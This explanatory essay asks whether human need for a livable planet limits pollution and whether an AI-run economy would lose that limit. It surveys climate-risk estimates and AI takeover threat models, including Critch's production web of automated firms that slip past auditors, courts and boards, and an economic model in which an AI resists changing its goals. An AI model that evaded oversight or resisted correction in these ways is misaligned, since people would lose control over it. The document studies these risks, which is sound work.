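# Human dependence on a livable planet as a limit on pollution, and whether an economy run by AI would lack it

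## Why climate damage is expected to stay short of human extinction

Few researchers expect climate change to kill everyone, even among those who expect it to kill a great many. One of their several explanations is that the people who run the power stations, buy the goods and elect the governments also have to live on the planet they are heating. As a result, harm to the planet should eventually hold back the economy that causes it.

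If that explanation accounts for much of the expected limit on climate damage, the limit might not hold in an economy run by AI. In such an economy, AI systems and robots would do nearly all the work and make most of the business decisions, whoever legally owned it. Machines don't need breathable air, a mild climate or food. Their economy might therefore keep polluting past the point at which an economy of people would have had to stop, and make the Earth unlivable for humans without anyone intending it.

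### What a bounded harm is

To call climate damage bounded is to say that it has a ceiling somewhere below the end of the species. The ceiling may be very high. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, proposed two markers for disasters on this scale. They speak of global decimation when a tenth of the world's population dies within years or decades and critical systems such as food supply break down, and of global catastrophe when the toll reaches a quarter. With some eight billion people alive, a quarter is two billion deaths. That would be a loss without precedent, and it would still count as bounded. (Kemp and colleagues concede that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary.)

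Extinction would require much more. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the very different environments people inhabit, and leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Human efforts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fail, which means that people's reactions to environmental damage could help prevent it from causing extinction.

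If climate change or pollution caused human extinction, it would do so through habitability loss, meaning a change in air, water, temperature or food supply that leaves a region, or the whole planet, unable to support human life. An island can become uninhabitable because its wells turn salty while the rest of the world stays habitable. The species is in danger only if nearly everywhere becomes uninhabitable, or if regional losses set off something worse.

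### Where the temperature is heading

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' promises with the Paris Agreement of 2015, which calls for keeping warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to no more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Its October 2026 report projects that current policies could bring 2.8°C of warming this century and more after that, according to a UN news story published by Global Issues (*Global warming will breach 1.5°C*, 2026). If every country carried out its national pledge and kept up a similar effort afterwards, warming would reach 2.6°C. In the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their net-zero emissions targets, it would reach 2.1°C, writes Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report.

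The outlook has worsened since the year before. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reports that warming would still reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges. UNEP attributes the change to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Projections have still fallen since countries adopted the agreement, when the expected range was 3–3.5°C. These figures are not reliable to a tenth of a degree. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* cites a UNEP report of September 2026 that gives 2.6°C under current policies, 0.2°C below the figure UNEP published a month later.

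Greenhouse gas emissions have nearly stopped growing. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose in 2025, but a drop in emissions from land use offset the increase, and Rogelj warns that the land-use figures vary from year to year.

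A plateau in emissions would not stop the warming anyway, because carbon dioxide accumulates. UNEP estimates, in a summary reproduced as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. In its most ambitious scenario, temperatures peak only around the time net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, near 2050. So a restraint that only slows the economy's emissions, whatever its source, delays reaching a given temperature. Capping warming requires bringing net emissions close to zero.

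The range of possible warming is wide even for a known path of emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a "very likely" range of 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 for SSP2-4.5, a middling emissions scenario. Much of the spread comes from climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, and its likely range is 2.5–4°C. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the worst scenarios are less probable than before because that range has narrowed. Kemp and colleagues look at the high end of the distribution and find an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C.

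### Estimates of the extinction risk, and a dissent

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. That includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as well as extinction, so the figure for extinction alone must be lower. His estimate for engineered pandemics was 1 in 30. In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, drawing on research by John Halstead, also concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. These are informed judgements by individuals, as there is no record of past cases to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reviewed the field in 2025, gives no number for climate change and describes the matter as still under debate.

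"Direct" here covers deaths from heat, drought, flood and failed harvests, but not from wars or epidemics that a changed climate might help to start. Kemp and colleagues' disagreement is mostly about these indirect effects. They argue that hardly anyone has done the work needed to justify a probability, and they do not offer a higher one than Ord's. Studies that counted the temperatures discussed in IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants. Kemp and colleagues suggest this is because the Paris targets drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, scientists dislike sounding alarmist, and risks that cascade from one system to another are hard to model.

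"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as international conflict or the spread of disease. It could strain many systems at once, so that food, finance and government fail together. And it could leave humanity too weak to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. The paper also describes speculative physical risks, including the break-up of low cloud decks over the oceans, which added about 8°C of warming in one simulation. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the break-up occurs in that model at around 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times the present concentration.

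Their most concrete example is heat. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. By around 2070 the number could be two billion, under a scenario of fairly high emissions and rapid population growth. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) calls that scenario implausible because it assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. This is a sound objection to the scenario's emissions, but it affects the date of the warming more than the amount. The scenario reaches 2.8°C around 2070, and UNEP now projects the same warming within the century under current policies. That projection doesn't establish how many people would be living in the hot regions by then. People also already live in places with an average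 of 29°C, so that temperature doesn't make a place uninhabitable.

Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but deny that these are neglected, since the most extreme emissions scenarios account for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. For the warming they consider plausible, economists project damage of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100, and even in a pessimistic scenario income per head more than doubles in most countries. They also worry that fear can lead to harmful policies, such as the coerced abortions that followed the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support the research but think it may make people feel that the problem is hopeless and so do nothing.

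Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) grant in *Reply to Burgess et al* that the highest emissions paths now look unlikely. They argue that the world could still reach the same temperatures if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue past 2100, when most models stop. They also object to equating catastrophe with high warming, and divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of turning out non-catastrophic, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one turns out catastrophic is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

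The sum is correct, but the 99% is an assumption chosen for the illustration, and the result depends on treating a bad outcome in any single layer as enough for disaster. High emissions would not be enough if the Earth's response were mild. The 5% also refers to catastrophe, which by the dissent's own definitions can leave three quarters of humanity alive. The dissent does not describe how climate change alone could kill the last survivors, but it does weaken confidence in the low estimates, and so in a ceiling on the damage, because those estimates rest on the same thin literature about extreme warming and social breakdown.

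### What might hold the damage down

Four things may keep climate damage short of human extinction. The fossil fuel that people could plausibly burn may not heat the planet enough to make every region uninhabitable. Technology may make clean energy cheaper than dirty energy. People adapt by moving, cooling their buildings and planting different crops. They also want to stay alive, which gives them a motive to stop polluting.

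That last candidate faces the problem of what economists call externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. A driver pays for petrol but not for a neighbour's asthma. Carbon dioxide affects everybody, including people not yet born, so almost none of the harm from one driver's emissions falls on that driver. A polluter's private wish for a livable planet therefore restrains that polluter very little. If human need limits pollution, it has to do so through the harm that many people suffer together.

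The general name for such a process is a stabilising feedback. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, describe it as a loop in which a rise in one quantity raises a second, and the rise in the second pushes the first back down. Here emissions raise harm, and harm lowers emissions. This can be called self-limiting feedback, and it comes in an automatic form and a deliberate one. (The Earth has feedbacks of its own, some of which run the other way. Thawing permafrost, for instance, releases gases that cause more warming.)

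Automatic feedback lowers emissions without anyone deciding to pollute less, because harmed workers and consumers produce and buy less. On a very hot day, for example, a roofing crew may quit at noon. It stops heating tar, and its supplier delivers fewer tiles. If the crew loses enough afternoons, its members also have less to spend. Kemp and colleagues point to the same mechanism on a larger scale when they warn that heat and humidity together reduce what outdoor workers can do. The size of the effect across a whole economy has to be measured, but the effect starts only after the damage has arrived.

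Deliberate feedback occurs when people who suffer harm, or expect to, choose to cut pollution through law, votes, ownership or purchases. For example, residents tired of smoke from coal stoves might elect a town council that bans the stoves. Because people can act on expected harm, deliberate feedback can begin decades before the worst damage, and it can target the pollution itself while leaving the rest of the economy running. It can also fail or be reversed, as when the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have real effects on emissions. It also reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Public concern does not account for all of the cuts, since solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and a utility may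 buy solar panels because they are cheap.

Both kinds of feedback work through people, either because heat can harm them or because they have the power to object. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that feedbacks can strengthen or weaken as conditions change, and that a system can then shift suddenly. Replacing most of the people in an economy with machines would be a large change in conditions. Whether it would matter for the climate depends on how much of the limit exists because the polluters are human, which the projections and risk estimates leave open. If physics and cheap clean energy set the limit, it would stay roughly where it is whoever ran the economy. If human need sets it, it will last only as long as harm to people slows production or motivates someone who can slow it.

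## The argument that an economy without people would lack this restraint

If human need does hold climate damage down, an economy that had stopped needing people would have one limit fewer. The reasoning from there to a warning about AI takes six steps:

1. An economy that relies on human workers, buyers and rulers cannot make the whole planet unlivable without first harming those people.
2. The harm reduces pollution, through automatic or deliberate feedback, before the damage reaches everyone.
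3. An AI-run economy would get its work from machines and its sales from other automated companies, and people would no longer have the power to stop it.
4. Machines can operate in conditions that kill people, so damage that is fatal to humans need not slow production.
5. Companies compete, and those that produce most drive out any that hold back to protect air, water or farmland.
6. Nothing inside such an economy would therefore stop it from changing the planet until people died.

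The last four steps come from published work, mostly by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors. The first two are a reconstruction, and state an assumption about the human economy that these writers mostly do not discuss and in places contradict.

An AI-run economy without restraint would be dangerous whether or not the human economy is restrained. The first two steps of the argument determine how far climate change is a guide to that danger. If they hold, Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 should not be applied to an AI-run economy, because it is for a world in which people do the polluting. If they fail, the danger would have to come from machines changing the planet more than people do.

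### The narrow range of conditions people can survive

The fullest statement of the point about machines' tolerance is the Human Fragility Argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). The argument relies on the paper's term "prepotent" for an AI technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, in a way that no group of people could then stop or reverse, even if everyone alive agreed to try. The technology could be many interacting systems, and it need not be more intelligent than people in every respect. A virus, for example, can kill a far more intelligent organism as a side effect of copying itself, because it only has to overcome the immune system.

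People need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, air and water free of many poisons, and temperatures, air pressure and radiation within certain limits. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. But people built the Mars rovers in factories on Earth, so a finished machine's toughness doesn't show what an economy of machines would need. A prepotent technology would keep changing the planet, and many kinds of change, if they went on long enough, would break one of the conditions for human life. Critch and Krueger grant that any one route to that result is unlikely, but there are many routes. They conclude that most possible future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable, and that a prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably bring one about.

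Kemp and colleagues used the same arithmetic for their five layers of climate risk. Suppose that ten conditions each had an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation fits this case better than it fits climate change, because a single failure here would be enough to make the planet unlivable, just as people with clean water would still die without oxygen. However, if one economy caused all the changes, the failures would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 40%.

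The argument is weaker where it treats the future Earth as a random draw. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But an economy on Earth starts with a habitable planet, and its own activities determine how far conditions move from that state. Whether the temperature or the air would exceed human limits depends on what the machines make and how much of it, which can't be determined by counting possible states of the Earth. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how the technology comes about and how much effort goes into safety, but they decline to estimate how much effort would be enough. They cite research on both sides. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex, tightly coupled systems fail catastrophically by default, but studies have found that some hazardous organisations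 run for decades without a disaster.

The definition of prepotence also assumes that deliberate feedback is already gone, because no group of people can stop a prepotent technology. The larger argument has to explain how people would lose that feedback.

### An economy that sells to itself

An early account is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who says the writer Nick Land partly inspired it. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry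 raw materials to other automated factories. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing without serving any human purpose.

The simplest economy without people has two firms. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each is the other's customer, so neither would lose a sale if people fell ill or died.

Alexander doubts that such loops would form easily. The first companies have to sell to people, the next sell to those companies, and so on, so every firm should trace back to some human demand and every share to some human owner. A closed loop would require an accident or a long drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the final customer, and each layer served the next slightly wrongly, the mine might end up doing something that no person wanted. He doesn't know whether a whole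 economy could become detached from human demand in this way. He also doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone had built an economy around it.

Companies run by people already damage the environment for profit and look for loopholes in the rules that restrain them. Alexander suggests that an automated company told to maximise shareholder value might go much further. In his extreme example, the company destroys South America to make money and kills many of its own shareholders in the process, because its goal is to maximise the value of their holdings, not to keep them alive. A human board would presumably stop well short of that, if only to save itself. An economy could therefore nominally have human owners and still lose the restraint that comes from their wish to stay alive, if their instructions to the machines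 left that wish out.

### The production web

Critch (2021) tells a longer story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and acknowledges the ascended economy as a forerunner. In this story, software that advises managers proves able to do their jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep producing with no input from humans. Within a few years most of the workers have left with generous retirement packages, and goods are very cheap.

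Up to this point nearly everyone is better off, which makes the web of companies hard to oppose. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their payments. Courts can't establish harm because they judge it by consumer welfare under competition law, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down.

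The companies then no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" gradually run out, until people can't survive. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and oxygen in the air, though he doesn't say what industrial process would use up the oxygen or how long that would take.

In this story, automatic feedback disappears once the companies sell mainly to one another, because they then lose little money when people are too ill or too poor to buy from them. Deliberate feedback disappears more slowly, as auditors, courts and boards each lose the means to act. In one variant, governments do demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but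 their governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

In another variant, factories are covering the Earth after little more than a year. Software organisations that trade on their own account win people over with free houses and food, then build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. People still realise too late what is happening and lose the same land, water and air.

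### Competition as a control loop

Critch retells the story with different steps in a different order because he thinks the order matters little. He compares the economy to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it recovers from interruptions and tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each part.

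Critch thinks competitive pressure keeps the production web on course, and he describes this pressure as a control loop. Suppose an automated cement company slowed its kilns to protect a city's drinking water. Its customers, also automated, would buy from a faster rival, and total output would return to about where it was. The same pressure pushes out human managers and workers, because they are slow too. This feedback is stabilising, like the one that may restrain pollution, but it works in the opposite direction because it counteracts any company's attempt to hold back. Fixing or shutting down a single company would therefore achieve little. Critch wants action on the competition itself as well as on the individual AI systems.

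An admirer of the post comments on the same page that Critch assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes revolt. Competition also rewards cheap production, which isn't always dirty. A company that switches to solar panels because they cost less than coal is responding to the same pressure. The loop eliminates restraint only where restraint costs money and no government imposes that cost on all the rivals at once. Both conditions are common today, so competition alone doesn't distinguish an AI-run economy from the present one, and the difference would have to lie in who is left to impose the cost.

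The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman objected that AI systems which did what their owners wanted would not let those owners die. Critch answered that alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want, can decline gradually. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would be slower than its competitors. On this account, each board gets the speed it asked for, and the failure lies in the boards' inability to reach an agreement.

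### People's dependence on the machines

Critch and Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist at Berkeley, present a further version in *TASRA* (2023). The paper classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, and uses the production web to illustrate harm for which no single group is responsible. In this version, the climate deteriorates while land, water and oxygen run out. The paper also contains the clearest statement of the missing restraint. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being".

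Those incentives apply to two of the three groups in the opening argument. A company that needs workers has a reason to keep them well enough to work, and one that needs customers has a reason to keep them alive and able to pay. The third group, people who govern, is different because a government can shut down a factory without working for it or buying from it. Critch and Russell therefore give a separate explanation for the failure of deliberate feedback, which is that people cannot agree on when to slow down and grow more dependent on the machines. They compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

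In the story, the machines can do without people, but people rely on the machines for their basic needs. Even the best ending, an orchestrated shutdown, brings decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, people fight the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence. A town that bans coal stoves can still heat its houses some other way, but people in this story would lose their food supply if they shut the machines down. A shutdown would thus hurt them more as the damage grew.

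The episode is fiction, and Critch and Russell present it as an illustration of one type of risk. It shows that the steps could fit together without anyone intending the result, but not how likely those steps are.

### Critch's estimate, and people who would accept replacement

In 2024 Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that people go extinct because they lose control of one of the first systems with general human-level abilities. He gave a further 50% chance of extinction through what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control of those first systems but gradually hand over the economy to AI, and then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050.

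He didn't divide the 50% among its causes, so it is not an estimate of the risk from pollution. In 2021 he gave a much lower figure, at least 10%, for the chance that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused an extinction this century that nobody chose. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one was a minimum and the later one includes extinction that some people go along with. Others who work on these risks are less pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100.

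Critch's figure depends heavily on people who expect machines to replace humanity within their own lifetimes and accept it, an attitude he calls successionism. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the change and to gain power from it until they too die. His evidence is his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he judges that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be content to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals.

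Critch's second answer to the puzzle about owners is successionism. An AI system could obey its owner perfectly and still help make the Earth unlivable, if the owner didn't mind. Successionism would also weaken deliberate feedback, which depends on the people with power wanting to go on living. But a tenth of the population is a small minority, and one reader replied that people strongly opposed to extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. For Critch's forecast to come true, the minority would have to gain control of a great deal of industry before the rest understood the danger, or the rest would have to understand it and fail to act.

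Another reader asked why pollution would be what killed people, since technology capable of replacing every industry might also produce weapons or cause accidents that would kill them much sooner. Critch agreed that an extinction completed within ten years would probably result from a loss of control. He applied industrial dehumanization to slower extinctions, which could begin in the same period and end around 2050.

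Critch wants governments and investors to protect industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful businesses keep a commercial interest in living people. He went into healthcare technology himself for this reason. The plan would use policy to rebuild the dependence on people that the present economy has by default. The reader who had asked about pollution also doubted that people could sustain such protection once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said it was therefore essential that people keep some of that power.

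### The missing comparison with human pollution

None of these writers argues outright that climate change is survivable because its causes are human and that AI would remove this protection. Supporters of a broader theory come closest. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, sets out the view that self-sufficient machine ecosystems would evolve towards expanding themselves and would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. One defender adds that people have "skin in the game" because they die too if they kill the organic life around them, whereas machines would belong to a separate ecosystem whose needs are toxic to humans. The defender draws this contrast without applying it to climate change. The theory also goes well beyond the six steps, because its supporters hold that no one could ever build such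 an ecosystem to be compatible with life. To establish that, they would have to rule out every possible method of control.

Other writers see continuity between the present economy and one run by AI, whereas the reconstructed argument needs a difference between them. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo criticizes economic growth and thinks that its pursuit has already undermined the biosphere and people's long-term survival. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, and adds that the same is true of the economy it feeds. Critch and Russell likewise use the fossil fuel industry as a precedent for the production web. People built that industry, and it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. They also compare the production web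 to an algal bloom, which sustains itself on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect, though the swimmers' illness is not what ends the bloom.

Critch and Krueger write that humans could already destroy themselves as a side effect of the changes they make, and that AI expands and accelerates this potential. To illustrate the acceleration, they imagine that ten years from now half of all people can think a thousand times faster. If polluting industries sped up most, they could rapidly destroy the environment. Everyone in this example still needs to breathe, but that need would limit the damage only if the harm slowed production, or moved someone to act, before it became fatal. An economy that still depended on people could therefore kill them too if it changed the planet faster than they could respond.

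## The argument in economic models of growth and extinction risk

Whether people would respond in time to a danger of their own making is a question economists have put into equations. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled a society whose growing consumption might kill everyone in it, but whose wealth also lets it buy protection. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, have since applied the model to an economy run by AI. (The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) In their notation, the risk that humanity goes extinct in a given year, if it has survived until then, is

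m = m̃ C^ε H^(−β)

C is humanity's total consumption that year. H is what it spends on safety, which for Aschenbrenner includes pollution control as well as nuclear treaties and secure laboratories. The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption and safety spending affect the risk. If ε is 0.4, for example, 10% more consumption raises the risk by about 4%. A larger β means that extra safety spending lowers the risk by more. The constant m̃ sets the overall level of risk.

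At a steady extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but is certain to go extinct eventually. It has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough for the sum of the risks over all future years to be finite.

If society always put the same share of its workers and scientists into safety, consumption and safety would grow at the same rate, and the outcome would depend on which exponent was larger. If ε were larger, the risk would grow without limit. Aschenbrenner suspects that ε is larger, because man-made risks grew over the past century even though the share of effort going into safety seems to have risen. He says he found no good data on that share.

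### Why richer people buy more safety

The share doesn't have to stay fixed. An extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and money is no use to the dead, so people give up more consumption to stay alive as they get richer. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000. If consumption rises fourfold to $80,000, the same formula gives $800,000, ten times as much.

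A poor society therefore spends little on safety, and its extinction risk rises with its consumption. As it grows richer, it moves workers, and later scientists, into safety work. Eventually safety grows so much faster than consumption that the risk falls. The risk follows an upside-down U, which economists call the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for ordinary pollutants.

This is deliberate feedback in mathematical form. The people in the model are selfish and impatient, and they buy safety because extinction would kill them. Automatic feedback is missing, since consumption carries on undisturbed until the year everyone dies. (Climate-economy models do include gradual damage.)

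In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced safety spending with a single choice. Technology sets society's maximum consumption, A, and a planner chooses the fraction x to consume, giving up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is m̃ A^a x^b, where b is larger than a, so a society that held its consumption steady and put every gain into safety would become safer. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk reaches 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. In the long run, technology would let consumption grow by 2% a year, but the planner limits that growth to 0.8%, and the risk falls by about 0.4% a year.

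Survival is possible in this model only if x falls towards zero fast enough, and a planner will choose that only if the value of extra consumption fades quickly. The number γ measures how quickly it fades. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last. The planner weighs the gain from consuming 1% more against the expected loss from 1% more risk. If γ is above 1, the gain shrinks towards zero while the value of humanity's future levels off, so the planner accepts ever less risk. If γ is 1 or below, the gain never fades enough, so the planner keeps accepting risks that fall too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

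Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, the hopeful case. The other case also matters here, because in it humans die out even though they know exactly what the risk is and choose what is best by their own standards.

### An AI in the planner's place

Growiec and Prettner consider what happens after an "AI takeover", meaning that AI systems make the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This needn't involve hostility, since companies might hand their decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, as in Critch's stories. They describe five ways this could go wrong, which they call failure modes. The second and fourth concern a livable planet most directly.

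In failure mode 2, the AI's goal covers only part of what people need. Consumption has two parts, C₁ and C₂, and the AI maximises wellbeing from C₁ alone. Supplying C₂ uses resources without advancing the AI's goal, so the AI supplies as little as possible, typically none. Growiec and Prettner's examples of C₂ are fresh water, specific nutrients, oxygen, and survivable air temperature and pressure. If providing C₁ without C₂ requires a technology that doesn't exist yet, people survive only until the AI invents it.

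Oxygen and mild weather are odd examples, because nobody manufactures them. An AI that spent nothing on oxygen would leave the air unchanged, and neither the model nor Critch's story includes a process that would use up the oxygen. The model fits better for goods that people already depend on someone to supply, such as piped water in a desert city.

Failure mode 4 can happen even if the AI starts out with goals that suit people. The goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the extinction risk, and the AI then resists changing them. Consumption grows and H stays at zero. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite risk when H is zero, so Growiec and Prettner drop the safety term and write m = m̃ C^ε, which is equivalent to holding safety constant. The side effects they consider include greenhouse gases, toxic pollutants, the chance of nuclear war or a lethal bioweapon,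 and the psychological harm of living without purpose. Extinction is eventually certain because nothing offsets the growth.

How soon the danger becomes serious depends on the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner use 1.75% a year for an economy in which human work is still the bottleneck. For a fully automated economy, they suggest 20–30%, based on past growth in computing power and assuming that energy and hardware won't run short. If risk rises in proportion to consumption (ε = 1) and safety stays fixed, a hundredfold rise in risk takes about 263 years at 1.75% growth and about 15 years at 30%, with continuous compounding.

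If the risk starts at 1 in 100,000 a year, roughly Toby Ord's estimate for climate change spread evenly over a century, the hundredfold rise brings it to 1 in 1,000 a year. The slow economy's total chance of extinction during that rise is about 5.5%, against less than 0.5% for the fast economy, because the slow economy spends much longer at each level of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same reasoning to argue that faster growth often improves the odds of survival. The December 2025 revision of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

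That conclusion depends on something reducing the risk later, either safer technology or more spending on safety. In failure mode 4, nothing reduces it. The fast economy's annual risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 in eighteen years. People would have had a few decades to notice the problem and correct it, compared with five centuries in the slow economy.

These figures depend heavily on the formula for the risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer to use two formulas in which the risk rises more slowly. In the first, it rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount of risk each year. Raising annual growth from 1.75% to 30% then cuts humanity's expected remaining time to about a quarter, for instance from 300 years to 72. In the second, the risk levels off however much the economy grows. There are no past human extinctions against which to check any of the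 three formulas.

### What the decision-maker values and knows

Growiec and Prettner expect a different outcome if the AI is corrigible, meaning that its goals adapt to new information and keep serving human welfare as it improves itself. Such an AI would learn that growth was becoming dangerous, count the danger against growth and spend on safety. The Kuznets curve would reappear, as it does for a human planner.

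The equations don't include whether the planner needs a livable planet to survive. The planner treats extinction as bad because its goal counts the wellbeing of living people, so a machine with the same goal and the same information would make the same choices. A human planner who didn't know about the risk would leave H at zero, just as the AI in failure mode 4 does.

A planner's values can greatly change how much extinction risk it will accept. Growiec and Prettner use their formula with a ceiling on yearly extinction risk to calculate how high that ceiling could be before a benevolent planner would refuse an AI-run economy growing at 30% a year. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner refuses if the yearly risk would eventually exceed about 0.009%. With γ at 1, the planner accepts up to about 1.7%, nearly 190 times as much. Both planners act for the same mortal population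 and differ only in how much they value extra consumption.

The models thus leave the original argument incomplete, because machines that did not need a livable planet might still preserve one if they valued human survival and could tell when it was in danger. Human dependence still matters, because people who need air are almost certain to care about it and they find out quickly when it turns bad. A machine would have to get the goal of protecting human survival, and the warning that it was in danger, some other way.

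### Where the formula fits badly

The formula makes extinction risk depend on human consumption, C. In the two-firm economy of steel and mining robots, people consume nothing, so the formula wrongly gives a risk of zero. In an AI-run economy, C would have to stand for total output instead.

The formula also leaves out the accumulation of carbon dioxide. If consumption stopped growing, the modeled risk would stay level, even though the planet would keep warming.

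Nobody knows the value of β, either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection AI safety research provides, and the same is true of safety spending in general. The value matters because Aschenbrenner finds that if β is so low that consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety spending lowers it, catastrophe comes whatever society does. He calls this case "surprisingly possible".

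*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, identifies an effect that could flatten the downward half of the curve. As extinction becomes more likely, people have less reason to invest in a future they may not see, including in preventing extinction, so fear of death can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it.

### Many competitors in place of one planner

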